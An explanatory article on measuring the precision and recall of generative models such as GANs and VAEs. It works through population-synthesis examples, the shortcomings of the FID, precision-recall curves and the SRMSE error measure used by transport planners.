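# Precision and recall for generative models: measuring infeasible outputs and missed modes

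## How a generative model can fail in two ways

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from a sample of real data and produces new data of the same kind, such as pictures, sentences, or the rows of a table. Precision, or feasibility, is the share of the generated data that could really occur. Recall, or diversity, is the share of the real data that the model can produce. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

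Transport planners, for example, forecast traffic by simulating the daily trips of everyone in a region. This requires a list of inhabitants with their ages, incomes, households and cars. Planners rarely have such a list, so they work from a household travel survey. Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, say these surveys usually cover about 1 to 5 percent of the population. Researchers therefore fit a generative model to the survey and use it to generate a whole population, which is called population synthesis.

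Suppose the resulting list includes a six-year-old who owns a car and leaves out all the elderly people who live alone in the countryside, although the region has thousands of them. The first error is a failure of precision, and the second is a failure of recall. The recall failure is harder to notice because every row in the list may look fine. It is also harder to repair, because a planner can delete impossible rows but can't restore missing people by filtering the list.

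### What the model has to learn

The model's target is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every full combination of attribute values. Borysov, Rich and Pereira (2018), in *Scalable Population Synthesis with Deep Generative Modeling*, use a toy population in which half the people are women without a car and half are men with one. Gender and car ownership each split evenly when taken separately, so only the joint distribution shows that women with cars and men without them have probability zero.

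An attribute combination is one full set of category values, such as "man, car". The support of the distribution is the set of combinations with positive probability, here two of the four possible. Both are also modes, meaning distinct kinds of output that are common in the data. In a real population, a mode is more like a cluster, such as employed parents in their forties with two cars, and the support also includes the rare variations around it.

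Most possible combinations of attributes never appear in a real table. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) uses a Danish travel survey with about 30,000 training records, in which four attributes (municipality of origin, municipality of destination, income class and labour market sector) allow more than four million combinations. Some combinations are missing because nobody has them and others because the survey happened not to reach anyone who does, and the counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

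Neural networks take numbers as input, so categories must be converted to numbers. The simplest method is one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If household size can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or "5 or more", a household of two becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A person is then represented by the vectors for all their attributes, joined end to end. In the largest experiment by Borysov and colleagues, 47 attributes became 357 entries after the researchers divided the numerical attributes into bins.

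One-hot vectors are a crude way to measure how similar two people are, because they place any two different categories of an attribute equally far apart. Kim and Bansal point out that the step from the late fifties to the early sixties may matter more than other steps between age groups, since people retire. An embedding is a learned vector representation in which distances are meant to reflect such differences in similarity. Kim and Bansal obtained theirs by training a network to fill in randomly hidden attributes of a person from the remaining ones. For images, researchers usually take the embedding from an inner layer of a network trained to recognise objects.

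### How a GAN and a VAE learn

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. It consists of two neural networks. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into a record *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes a record and returns the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them, adjusting the discriminator to label records more accurately and then adjusting the generator so that its records get higher ratings. Both steps act on the same quantity:

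$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* stands for a real record. If the generator produces a licensed driver aged 5 to 15, an example from Garrido and colleagues, a well-trained discriminator rates that record as almost certainly fake, and the next update shifts the generator away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator returns ½ for every record.

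When the discriminator is perfect, the generator in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence can fail to provide a useful gradient when the distributions do not overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the example of two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The divergence between them is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it provides no gradient for bringing them together. The Wasserstein distance between them is θ. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) informally describes this distance as the minimum total of mass times distance travelled when moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other.

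A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a "critic", which returns a score instead of a probability. Training the critic widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated records, under a limit on how steeply the score may change. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this limit by clipping the critic's weights to a small range, a method they called "clearly terrible". Kim and Bansal use a later version that penalises the critic's gradient instead. They chose a Wasserstein GAN because their data are categorical. Real records consist of exact zeros and ones, but a generator in training outputs fractions in between, so the two distributions barely overlap.

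The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) proposed in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, has no opponent. An encoder maps each record *x* to a small bell curve in a "latent" space, usually one with far fewer dimensions than the data. Training draws a point *z* from that curve, and a decoder maps *z* back to a probability for each category. The objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the record:

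$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder gives the original record a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the encoder's bell curve *q(z|x)* is from a fixed prior *p(z)*, usually a standard normal distribution. To generate new people, the model draws *z* from the prior and decodes it, without using the encoder.

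In the toy population of women without cars and men with cars, the reconstruction term pushes the codes of the two types apart, while the divergence term pulls both towards zero. After 1,000 steps, Borysov and colleagues found the codes at about −0.89 and +0.89, and the decoder switched from one type to the other at zero.

### Why GANs drop modes and VAEs smear them

In the GAN formula, only the expectation over *z* depends on the generator, and it averages over the records the generator produces. If the generator never produces a certain rural pensioner, that person does not enter the average. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for a fixed discriminator, the best generator puts all its output on the points with the highest ratings. The generator has only an indirect incentive to cover everyone else, which arises once the discriminator has changed and no longer rates the overproduced records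 highly.

If the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, many values of *z* produce the same output. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario"; it is now usually called mode collapse. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, stress that the few surviving prototypes are still meaningful samples. Inspecting them one by one therefore reveals nothing wrong.

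Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein variant makes mode collapse impossible if one trains the critic to its optimum before each generator step, and they report a drastic reduction in mode dropping. Their algorithm only approximates that condition, with five critic steps for each generator step. Kim and Bansal, who used the improved version on survey data, say it still ignores some minor combinations.

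A VAE's loss averages over the real records instead. If the model gave a training record zero probability, its log-probability would be minus infinity, so training forces the model to give some probability to every record in the sample, even a lone pensioner. The loss penalizes probability placed on impossible people only lightly, through the probability this takes away from possible ones.

The latent space makes that mistake easy. Borysov and colleagues observe that points on a line between two people's codes can decode to people who mix the attributes of both. In their toy case, gender and car ownership switch at the same point, so no mixture appears. If they had switched at slightly different points, the codes in between would have decoded to women with cars or men without them. Dozens of attributes are unlikely to all switch together. Some of the resulting mixtures will be real people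 whom the survey missed, and others will be infeasible, such as six-year-olds who own cars.

In images, the smearing appears as blur. Arjovsky and colleagues trace it to the noise that likelihood training needs to cover all the examples. In one model they cite, the best noise level was around 0.1 per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

These are only tendencies. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) still called the contrast between GANs and VAEs "folklore" when they set out to confirm it on images. In Kim and Bansal's survey data, the unmodified GAN and VAE differ in recall by less than one percentage point.

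### Why a single score hides the difference

Image researchers have long relied on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced. To compute it, one passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the embeddings. One then fits a multivariate Gaussian to each set and measures the distance between the two Gaussians:

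$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_x - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_x + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_x\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The μ are the means and the Σ the covariances of the real (*x*) and generated (*g*) embeddings. A lower value is better.

The FID stays the same when *x* and *g* are swapped, so it cannot distinguish a dropped mode from an added one. Suppose one data set has two clusters and another has only one of them. The model has dropped a mode if the real data have both clusters, and has added a mode if the real data have only one.

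Sajjadi and colleagues found pairs of trained models that show this. Two GANs trained on handwritten digits had FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other produced poor digits that seemed to cover all ten. Two models trained on faces, with FIDs of 65 and 62, differed in much the same way. Sajjadi and colleagues also ran a controlled test with real photographs, using five classes of object as the real data. A set with one of those classes removed and a set with a sixth class added had similar FIDs.

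The FID is still useful for detecting that something is wrong, since it rises both when a model misses modes and when it produces modes that aren't in the data. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the FID's successors, which use newer embeddings or drop the Gaussian assumption but are still symmetric.

They also object that a low FID requires only a matching mean and covariance. A random sample of 10,000 real images, under 1 percent of the ImageNet training set, scored 4.13 against the full set, and a sample of 50,000 scored 0.85. Both scores would normally count as very strong. This shows that a model could get an excellent score by memorising a small part of its training data. It is weak evidence about mode dropping, because a random subset of real images drops no common mode.

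Sajjadi and colleagues' answer was to report two quantities, precision and recall, where the FID reports one.

### Four groups of attribute combinations

Transport researchers encountered the same two failures while working on the empty cells. The traditional method, re-weighting, gives each survey respondent a weight so that the totals match known population figures, and it can only repeat people already in the survey. Borysov and colleagues showed that a more sophisticated method can have the same defect. They tested a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one attribute at a time given all the others, using probabilities from the survey's frequency tables. When every attribute was categorical, each person it generated was a copy of a training record, and with 47 attributes it only reproduced the record it started from.

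In the toy population, a sampler that starts from a woman without a car can never reach the men with cars, because changing either attribute alone leads to a combination with probability zero. Borysov and colleagues proposed the VAE as a way to generate people missing from the sample. A year later, Garrido and colleagues applied the Wasserstein GAN to the problem and defined the vocabulary in terms of sets.

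Their largest set holds every conceivable combination. Inside it lies the set that occurs in the population, and inside that the set that occurs in the survey. A sampling zero is a combination in the population but not in the survey; population synthesis already knew this as the "zero-cell" problem. A structural zero lies outside the population altogether. That term they took from statistical disclosure control, the field that studies how to release data without exposing individuals. Kim and Bansal lay the model's own output over these sets, which gives four groups:

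| Group | In the training sample? | In the population? | Does the model generate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared combination | yes | yes | yes |
| Missing combination | yes | yes | no |
| Sampling zero | no | yes | ideally yes |
| Structural zero | no | no | ideally no |

Precision falls when the model generates structural zeros, which are combinations that cannot occur in the population. Recall falls when the model fails to generate combinations that do occur, including sampling zeros, which are absent from the survey. The rural pensioners are a sampling zero if the survey interviewed none of them. Otherwise, they are a combination in the data that the model missed.

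Sampling zeros and structural zeros look identical in the training sample, where both have a count of zero. A model that generates only combinations found in the sample has perfect precision but produces no sampling zeros, while one that generates new combinations will produce some of both kinds. Hand-written rules can exclude obvious structural zeros, such as children with university degrees. Borysov and colleagues consider such rules unworkable when there are many attributes, because some contradictions involve several at once, such as an employed person who lives close to work but has a long commute.

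Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that "impossible" sometimes means "very unlikely", and that giving every child under 15 an income of zero is a reasonable simplification. In practice, researchers compare generated records with a set of real ones, the reference data, and count anything absent from those data as a structural zero. A rare but real person missing from the reference data therefore counts as an error, just as the six-year-old car owner does.

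## Precision and recall between two known distributions

Call the real distribution *P* and the model's distribution *Q*, and suppose that a researcher knows both exactly. Precision is then the probability that a record drawn from the model lies in the support of the real distribution. Recall is the probability that a real record lies in the support of the model's distribution:

$$\text{precision} = Q(\mathrm{supp}\,P), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\mathrm{supp}\,Q)$$

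Here supp means the support. Recent work still starts from these definitions. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, state them but note that nobody can compute them for real data because the supports are unknown. With known distributions there is no sampling error, so any fault comes from the definition itself.

Take a population with four conceivable kinds of people:

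| Outcome | Real share *P* | Generated share *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with a car | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Adult without a car | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Child without a car | 0.2 | 0 |
| Child with a car | 0 | 0.2 |

The model generates children who own cars, which the real distribution does not contain, and never generates a child without a car. The two supports share only the adults, so precision is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and recall is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

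Swapping *P* and *Q* swaps the two scores, so the precision of the model with respect to the data is the recall of the data with respect to the model. Together, the scores can therefore distinguish a dropped mode from an added one, which the FID cannot do.

### The difference from classification

The terms precision and recall come from information retrieval and classification. For a spam filter, precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter flags. Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of spam messages flagged.

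For a generative model, precision adds up *Q* over the shared support and recall adds up *P* over it. They have no such common count, so one can change without the other. If the model above gave 0.6 to adults with a car and 0.3 to children with a car, precision would fall to 0.7 and recall would stay at 0.8.

Precision-recall curves mean different things for classifiers and generative models. A spam filter gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold. Each threshold produces a table of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives one point on the curve. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) likewise describes the curve for forecasts as derived from a family of contingency tables. The filter's user picks a threshold and gets the precision and recall at that point. Sajjadi and colleagues stress that the curve for a generative model describes one fixed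 distribution. Its points do not correspond to different settings of the model, so a user cannot choose to operate at one of them.

### Why supports are too lenient

The support definitions do not distinguish a probability of one half from a probability of one in a billion. Suppose that half the population lives in the city and half in the countryside, and that the model gives the countryside a total probability of one in a billion, spread over everyone who lives there. Recall is 1, because every real person lies in the model's support. Precision is also 1 if the model generates no impossible people. Yet a sample of a million people from this model would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including anyone from the countryside.

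Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019) make the same objection in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, with a drawing of two clearly different distributions whose support precision and recall are both close to perfect. *CADMA* (2026) starts from the support definition of recall and objects that, under the usual estimates, a few generated samples can make many real regions look covered.

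The problem is worse with continuous data. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so any two Gaussians have precision 1 and recall 1, however far apart their centres are. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) give a starker example, in which the real distribution is white noise over images and the model produces one photograph of a dog with a little noise added. Every image has positive density under white noise, so the model's precision is 1, although the photograph looks nothing like a typical sample of noise.

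They also point out that the formula *Q*(supp *P*) is imprecise for continuous distributions. One can add a set of zero probability to the support of *P* without changing *P*, and *Q* may put a lot of mass on that set. They instead use a "co-support", a region that contains all the mass the two distributions have in common and in which any part with zero probability under one also has zero probability under the other. Tables of categories don't need this fix, since their support is a list of combinations, but they still have the one-in-a-billion problem.

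### From two numbers to a curve

Sajjadi and colleagues began from the shared support. Any probability that *P* places outside it, such as the children without cars, is a loss of recall, and any that *Q* places outside it is a loss of precision. If *P* and *Q* had the same proportions inside the shared support, the two support scores would describe every difference between them.

In the four-outcome example, 62.5 percent of real adults have a car, compared with 87.5 percent of generated adults. Based on the two distributions alone, this difference can equally be described as too many adults with cars, which is a fault of precision, or too few adults without cars, which is a fault of recall.

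So Sajjadi and colleagues let the division vary. By their definition, *Q* has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ allows one to write both *P* and *Q* as mixtures that contain it:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here μ is the part the two distributions share. The remainders are ν<sub>P</sub>, which the model misses, and ν<sub>Q</sub>, which it produces in excess. Different choices of μ give different pairs of precision and recall.

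Checking every possible μ would be hopeless, but a short argument avoids it. The remainders cannot be negative, so the definition only requires that βμ(ω) ≤ *P*(ω) and αμ(ω) ≤ *Q*(ω) for every outcome ω. Now fix the ratio λ = α/β. Dividing the second condition by λ gives βμ(ω) ≤ *Q*(ω)/λ, so βμ(ω) can be at most the smaller of *P*(ω) and *Q*(ω)/λ. The probabilities in μ add up to 1. Summing over all outcomes therefore gives an upper limit for β, and a μ proportional to those minima reaches the limit. The best attainable pair for each λ is

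$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\Big(P(\omega),\, \frac{Q(\omega)}{\lambda}\Big) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

As λ runs from zero to infinity, the pair traces out the precision-recall curve.

One can read α(λ) as the share of the generated data that remains after capping each outcome at λ times its real frequency. With λ = 2, a model may produce some kind of person at up to twice the real rate without losing precision. When λ is very large, the cap removes only outcomes whose real probability is zero, which leaves *Q*(supp *P*), the support precision.

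Recall, β(λ), is defined the same way with the roles of the two distributions swapped. It is the share of the real data that remains after capping each outcome's frequency at 1/λ times its generated frequency. As λ approaches zero, the cap removes only the outcomes that the model never generates, so recall approaches *P*(supp *Q*). *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (2023) calls λ the trade-off parameter and shows two models, one better at large λ and the other at small λ.

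At λ = 1 both formulas become the sum of min(*P*, *Q*), the plain overlap of the two distributions. The smaller of *P* and *Q* is *P* minus whatever excess *P* has over *Q*. The overlap is therefore 1 minus the sum of those excesses, and that sum is the total variation distance, which is also the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one event. Precision and recall at this point both equal one minus the total variation distance. Sykes and colleagues use a version that holds for every λ:

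$$\alpha(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\omega} \big|\lambda P(\omega) - Q(\omega)\big|$$

### The curve for the four outcomes

Only the two kinds of adult contribute to the sums, since each kind of child has probability zero under one of the distributions.

| λ | From adults with a car | From adults without a car | Precision α(λ) | Recall β(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
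| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The curve passes through the (precision, recall) points (0.8, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7). At the middle point, both values equal the overlap between *P* and *Q*, which is one minus their total variation distance. *P* exceeds *Q* by 0.2 each for adults and children without a car, so the distance is 0.4 and the overlap is 0.6.

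Precision reaches its maximum of 0.8 at λ = 1.4, the factor by which the model overproduces adults with cars. Increasing λ further lowers recall without raising precision, so (0.8, 0.4) lies on a flat stretch of the curve. At the other end of the curve, recall reaches 0.8 only when precision has dropped to 0.267. The support definitions give the pair (0.8, 0.8), which lies outside the curve because no single λ gives both scores.

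The model that almost entirely omits the countryside has a precision of 1 at a recall of one half. Raising recall to 1 requires lowering λ to two in a billion, which lowers precision to the same value. Except very close to the axis, the curve matches that of a model with no rural people at all.

### Reading its shape

Only a perfect model's curve reaches the corner (1, 1). If the supports do not overlap, the curve shrinks to the origin. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the cases in between with mixtures of Gaussians. If the model's only error is a missing mode, the curve stops short of full recall. If its only error is an extra mode, the curve stops short of full precision. If it has the right modes in the wrong proportions, the curve reaches full precision and full recall at different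 points, joined by a sloping line. The four-outcome example combines all three errors, so its curve stops 0.2 short of full precision and 0.2 short of full recall, with a slope in between.

Sajjadi and colleagues tested this on the same photographs, where removing a class and adding one had given similar FIDs. Removing classes lowered recall and adding ones not in the reference set lowered precision, as the theory requires. They also tested recall on sentences about five topics, which they converted to vectors with a language network. Recall rose as the second set of sentences covered more of the topics.

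The curves of two models can also cross, in which case the better model depends on how much recall one needs. In another pair of digit-drawing GANs with equal FIDs, one model drew only a few digits but drew them well, while the other drew all of them badly. The first had higher precision up to a recall of about 0.6, and the second had higher precision beyond that. A separate digit classifier supported this reading. Its average confidence was 96.7 percent on the first model's output and 88.6 percent on the second's, and its counts of each digit showed that the first model left some out.

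### Curves from classifiers

Sajjadi and colleagues proved their results for distributions over a finite set of outcomes. To apply them to images, they embedded real and generated images together, grouped them into 20 clusters, and compared the fraction of each set that fell in each cluster. In *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019) extended the definition to arbitrary distributions, including continuous ones, and found a second way to compute the curve.

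Suppose a coin toss decides whether a record comes from *P* or from *Q*, and a classifier has to label it as real or generated. For a given λ, take the classifier that labels a record real whenever λ*P* is at least as large as *Q* there. Simon and colleagues proved that

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \lambda \cdot \Pr(\text{labelled generated} \mid \text{real}) + \Pr(\text{labelled real} \mid \text{generated})$$

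With λ = 1 in the four-outcome example, this classifier labels everyone with a car as generated and everyone without a car as real. It mislabels half of the real people and a tenth of the generated ones, and these error rates sum to 0.6, as before. With λ = 2, it labels adults with cars as real too. It makes no mistakes on real people and mislabels 0.8 of the generated ones, which gives a precision of 0.8. High precision means that the classifier cannot easily separate real people from generated ones. Siry and colleagues warn that the resulting curve is not this classifier's own precision-recall curve, because each point combines its two error rates.

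No other classifier can achieve a smaller sum, so an imperfect classifier trained on samples will overestimate the curve, apart from random error. Simon and colleagues trained ten linear classifiers on Inception embeddings and took the median of their outputs. They then tried every threshold on held-out records and kept the smallest sum for each λ.

They compared the classifier with clustering in cases where they knew the correct curve. In one, both data sets contained 80 classes of ImageNet photographs, and they varied the proportion of shared classes from none to all. Precision and recall should both equal that proportion. With only 20 clusters, clustering grouped photographs from unrelated classes together, so the curves were much too high. More clusters did not always help. In another case, the real data were faces, about 60 percent of them female, and the second set contained only female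 faces. The curve should have dropped sharply at a recall of 0.6. The classifier reproduced the drop, but clustering smoothed it out at every number of clusters they tried.

Djolonga and colleagues proved that grouping outcomes always makes a curve look better than the true one. For example, if we merge the two kinds of child among the four outcomes into a single category, *P* and *Q* both give it probability 0.2. Support precision and recall both rise to 1, and the overlap rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although every child the model generates still has a car. Small samples can have the opposite effect, because a group that happens to contain no generated records looks like a missing mode, and the curve is then too low.

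Simon and colleagues note that even the best image models of the time left artefacts, so a perfect classifier working on raw pixels could separate real from generated images without error. The supports would then not overlap, and every model's curve would shrink to the origin. Researchers therefore compute the curve on embeddings, and it describes only the features that the embedding keeps. For images from the generator BigGAN, clustering showed that the real and generated distributions were similar, but the classifier separated them easily. Simon and colleagues suspected that BigGAN produced too little variety within each class, but they left the question open.

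### A family of curves

Djolonga and colleagues give a framework that covers both the curve and the support scores. They introduce a third distribution *R* and measure how far it lies from *P* and from *Q* with the Rényi divergence, a measure of difference with an adjustable order. For each order, they keep only those *R* for which neither divergence can decrease without the other increasing, and they plot the resulting pairs of divergences.

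At infinite order, the divergence of *R* from *Q* is the logarithm of the largest ratio *R*/*Q*. Negating this and exponentiating gives the largest α for which *Q* ≥ α*R* at every outcome. Sajjadi and colleagues imposed the same condition on μ, so the plot at this order is their curve on a logarithmic scale. At order zero, the divergence depends only on where the distributions have any mass, and the result is the pair of support scores. The one-in-a-billion problem arises here because frequencies have no effect. Order one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the VAE objective.

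Siry and colleagues showed that two more curves, which researchers had proposed independently, can each be converted into the precision-recall curve. One is the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's hits against its false alarms. The other is a generalised form of the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe income inequality. The choice between these curves is therefore largely a matter of presentation.

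Siry and colleagues also corrected an error in the definition by Simon and colleagues, which always allowed precision 1 at recall 0. In the four-outcome example, setting μ to *Q* and β to zero would give the model perfect precision even though it generates children who own cars. Siry and colleagues exclude this by requiring μ to have mass only where both *P* and *Q* do.

*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) replaces the single recall score with two. One measures whether the model reaches the common regions of the real data, and the other measures whether it reproduces the full variation within each mode. The metric's third component measures precision.

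### Estimating the whole curve

Until recently there was little theory on how well one can estimate such a curve from samples, and Sykes and colleagues supply some. They keep the classifier view but replace the trained classifier with simple rules. One rule takes a vote among a record's *k* nearest neighbours, real and generated, with a weight that shifts the balance between the two. Another compares how many real and generated records lie within a fixed distance of the record. The researchers use half the data to set up the rule and the other half to measure its errors.

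For the voting rule, they proved that the expected estimate converges to the true curve if *k* grows with the sample size *N* but more slowly, for example as the square root of *N*. For estimates based on a fixed distance they give a rate. If the distributions are smooth and have thin tails, the expected error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\lambda + 1}{N^{1/(2+d)}}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions. In 64 dimensions it takes about 70 billion billion times as much. This is an upper bound, and Sykes and colleagues have not yet proved that no method can do better, so it is a reason for caution more than a measurement of the actual error.

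Their experiments suggest that the caution is warranted. With 10,000 points in 64 dimensions and four well-separated clusters, the voting rule came very close to the true curve, including the part where the model had the proportions wrong. But this case is easy despite its 64 dimensions. They then fitted Gaussians to embeddings of real faces and of faces generated by StyleGAN, and compared the areas under the estimated and true curves. The overlap of the two areas, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, fell from about 0.9 in two dimensions to about 0.3 in fifty. No method was consistently the best across all the tests.

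They also showed that several popular scores based on nearest neighbours estimate the two ends of the curve. They consider these the wrong quantities to estimate, because the ends depend on the rarest records, which a finite sample is least likely to contain. For distributions with infinite tails, both true values are also always 1.

### Why most papers report two numbers

In practice, researchers have generally reported the two support scores, which are the end points of the curve, rather than the whole curve. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), which introduced the nearest-neighbour estimate now in common use, returned to these two scores and argued that they are enough to separate sample quality from coverage. Sykes and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity and to the intuitive meaning of the end points. A pair of numbers also fits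 into a table of results. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), a paper on image generation, reports one precision and one recall value for each model next to the FID. The researchers used the standard code to compute the scores that were missing for some rival models.

One can also reduce the curve to two numbers without going to its ends. Sajjadi and colleagues use the *F* score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision *p* and recall *r*:

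$$F_b = \frac{(1+b^2)\,p\,r}{b^2 p + r}$$

The F-score combines precision and recall into one number, using a weight *b* that favors recall when it is above 1 and precision when it is below 1. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* summarizes each model's curve by its highest F-score for *b* = 8 and its highest for *b* = 1/8. The paper uses these two values to compare 800 trained models, 100 VAEs and 100 of each of seven kinds of GAN. On pictures of clothing, the VAEs generally had lower precision than the GANs, higher recall, or both, as is commonly believed.

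The *F* scores handle the one-in-a-billion model well. Its support recall is 1, but its *F*<sub>8</sub> is about 0.50 because the small part of the curve with full recall has almost no precision. For the four-outcome model, the recall-weighted score is 0.78 and the precision-weighted score is 0.80, both close to the support scores. However, each *F* score depends on a single point of the curve, and Sykes and colleagues observe that it barely changes when the shared modes have the wrong proportions. They suggest alternatives such as the precision at a recall of 0.05, or the point where a line from the origin cuts the area under the curve in half.

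Reducing precision and recall further, to a single number, again hides whether a model misses modes or produces infeasible outputs. The area under the curve is one half both for a model that drops one of two equal modes and for one that adds a second mode of equal size to a real distribution with only one. The sum of the two support scores, which *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) describes as a common combination, is 1.5 in both cases.

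The support scores suit synthetic populations better than images. Whether a child can own a car depends on the support, and a list of combinations has no infinite tails. However, the scores don't measure whether the frequencies are correct. If the four-outcome model gave its adults the correct rate of car ownership, its support precision and recall would both still be 0.8.

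## What marginal and pairwise checks miss

Planners usually judge a synthetic population by its frequencies, which the support scores do not measure. A marginal table, or margin, gives the share of people in each category of one attribute, such as the share who own a car. A bivariate, or pairwise, table gives the share in each combination of two attributes. Planners check a model's fit by comparing these tables for the generated and real people.

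### The standard error measure

The usual measure of the difference is the standardised root mean square error, or SRMSE. *DATGAN* (2022), a paper on generating synthetic tables, traces it to work by Müller and Axhausen in 2010 and notes that most transport papers on population synthesis use it. Take a table with *N* cells, where cell *c* has a real share π<sub>c</sub> and a generated share π̂<sub>c</sub>. One computes the root mean square of the gaps and divides it by the average real share. The shares add up to one, so that average is 1/*N*, and the formula simplifies:

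$$\text{SRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c (\hat\pi_c - \pi_c)^2}}{1/N} = \sqrt{N \sum_c (\hat\pi_c - \pi_c)^2}$$

A value of zero means the two tables are identical. The division puts tables of different sizes on a similar scale, because a gap of one percentage point is small in a table with two cells and large in a table with a hundred.

The population of adults and children with and without cars gives three tables:

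| Table | Real shares | Generated shares | SRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (adult, child) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 |
| Car (yes, no) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Age and car (four cells) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.8 |

The car table has two gaps of 0.4, so its SRMSE is the square root of 2 × (0.16 + 0.16), which is 0.8. The age table fits perfectly, although every generated child owns a car and no real child does.

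Papers apply the formula differently, so their values are not directly comparable. Kim and Bansal compute a single SRMSE over the cells of all pairwise tables. Darsel, Côme and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time*, compute one for each pair of attributes and take the average. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) counts only combinations with a non-zero share. If the sum skips the empty cells as well, the pairwise score in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because the cell for children with cars drops out.

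Planners rely on margins because statistical offices publish them for the whole population. For example, INSEE, the French statistics institute, publishes projections by age, sex and *département*, and Darsel and colleagues use these attributes to update a population from an earlier year. A planner can thus check margins against figures for an entire region even if the only individual records come from a small survey.

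Traditional re-weighting methods also use the published totals. Iterative proportional fitting scales the survey respondents' weights so that the weighted totals match the first published margin, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the margins match.

### Perfect pairwise fit, half the people infeasible

Suppose we record whether each person in a population has a driving licence, a car and a job. In this artificial example, every real person has either none of the three or exactly two, so only four combinations occur, and each describes a quarter of the population. The model generates all eight conceivable combinations equally often.

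In both the real and the generated data, half of the people have a licence, half have a car and half have a job. A quarter of the people in each dataset have both a licence and a car. In the real data, nobody in that quarter has a job, but in the generated data half of them do. Every other cell of the pairwise tables also matches, so the marginal and pairwise SRMSE are all exactly zero. Precision is 0.5, however, because half of the generated people have combinations of attributes that cannot exist.

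If the real population contains all eight combinations and the model generates only the even ones, the tables still match, but now the model misses half of the population. If the real people are all even and the generated people all odd, the two populations have nobody in common:

| Real combinations | Generated combinations | Precision | Recall | Marginal and pairwise SRMSE | Three-way SRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
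| Even | All eight | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All eight | Even | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Even | Odd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A table of all three attributes together does reveal the error. But its SRMSE is the same for the model that generates infeasible people and the model that misses real ones, because squaring the gaps removes their sign.

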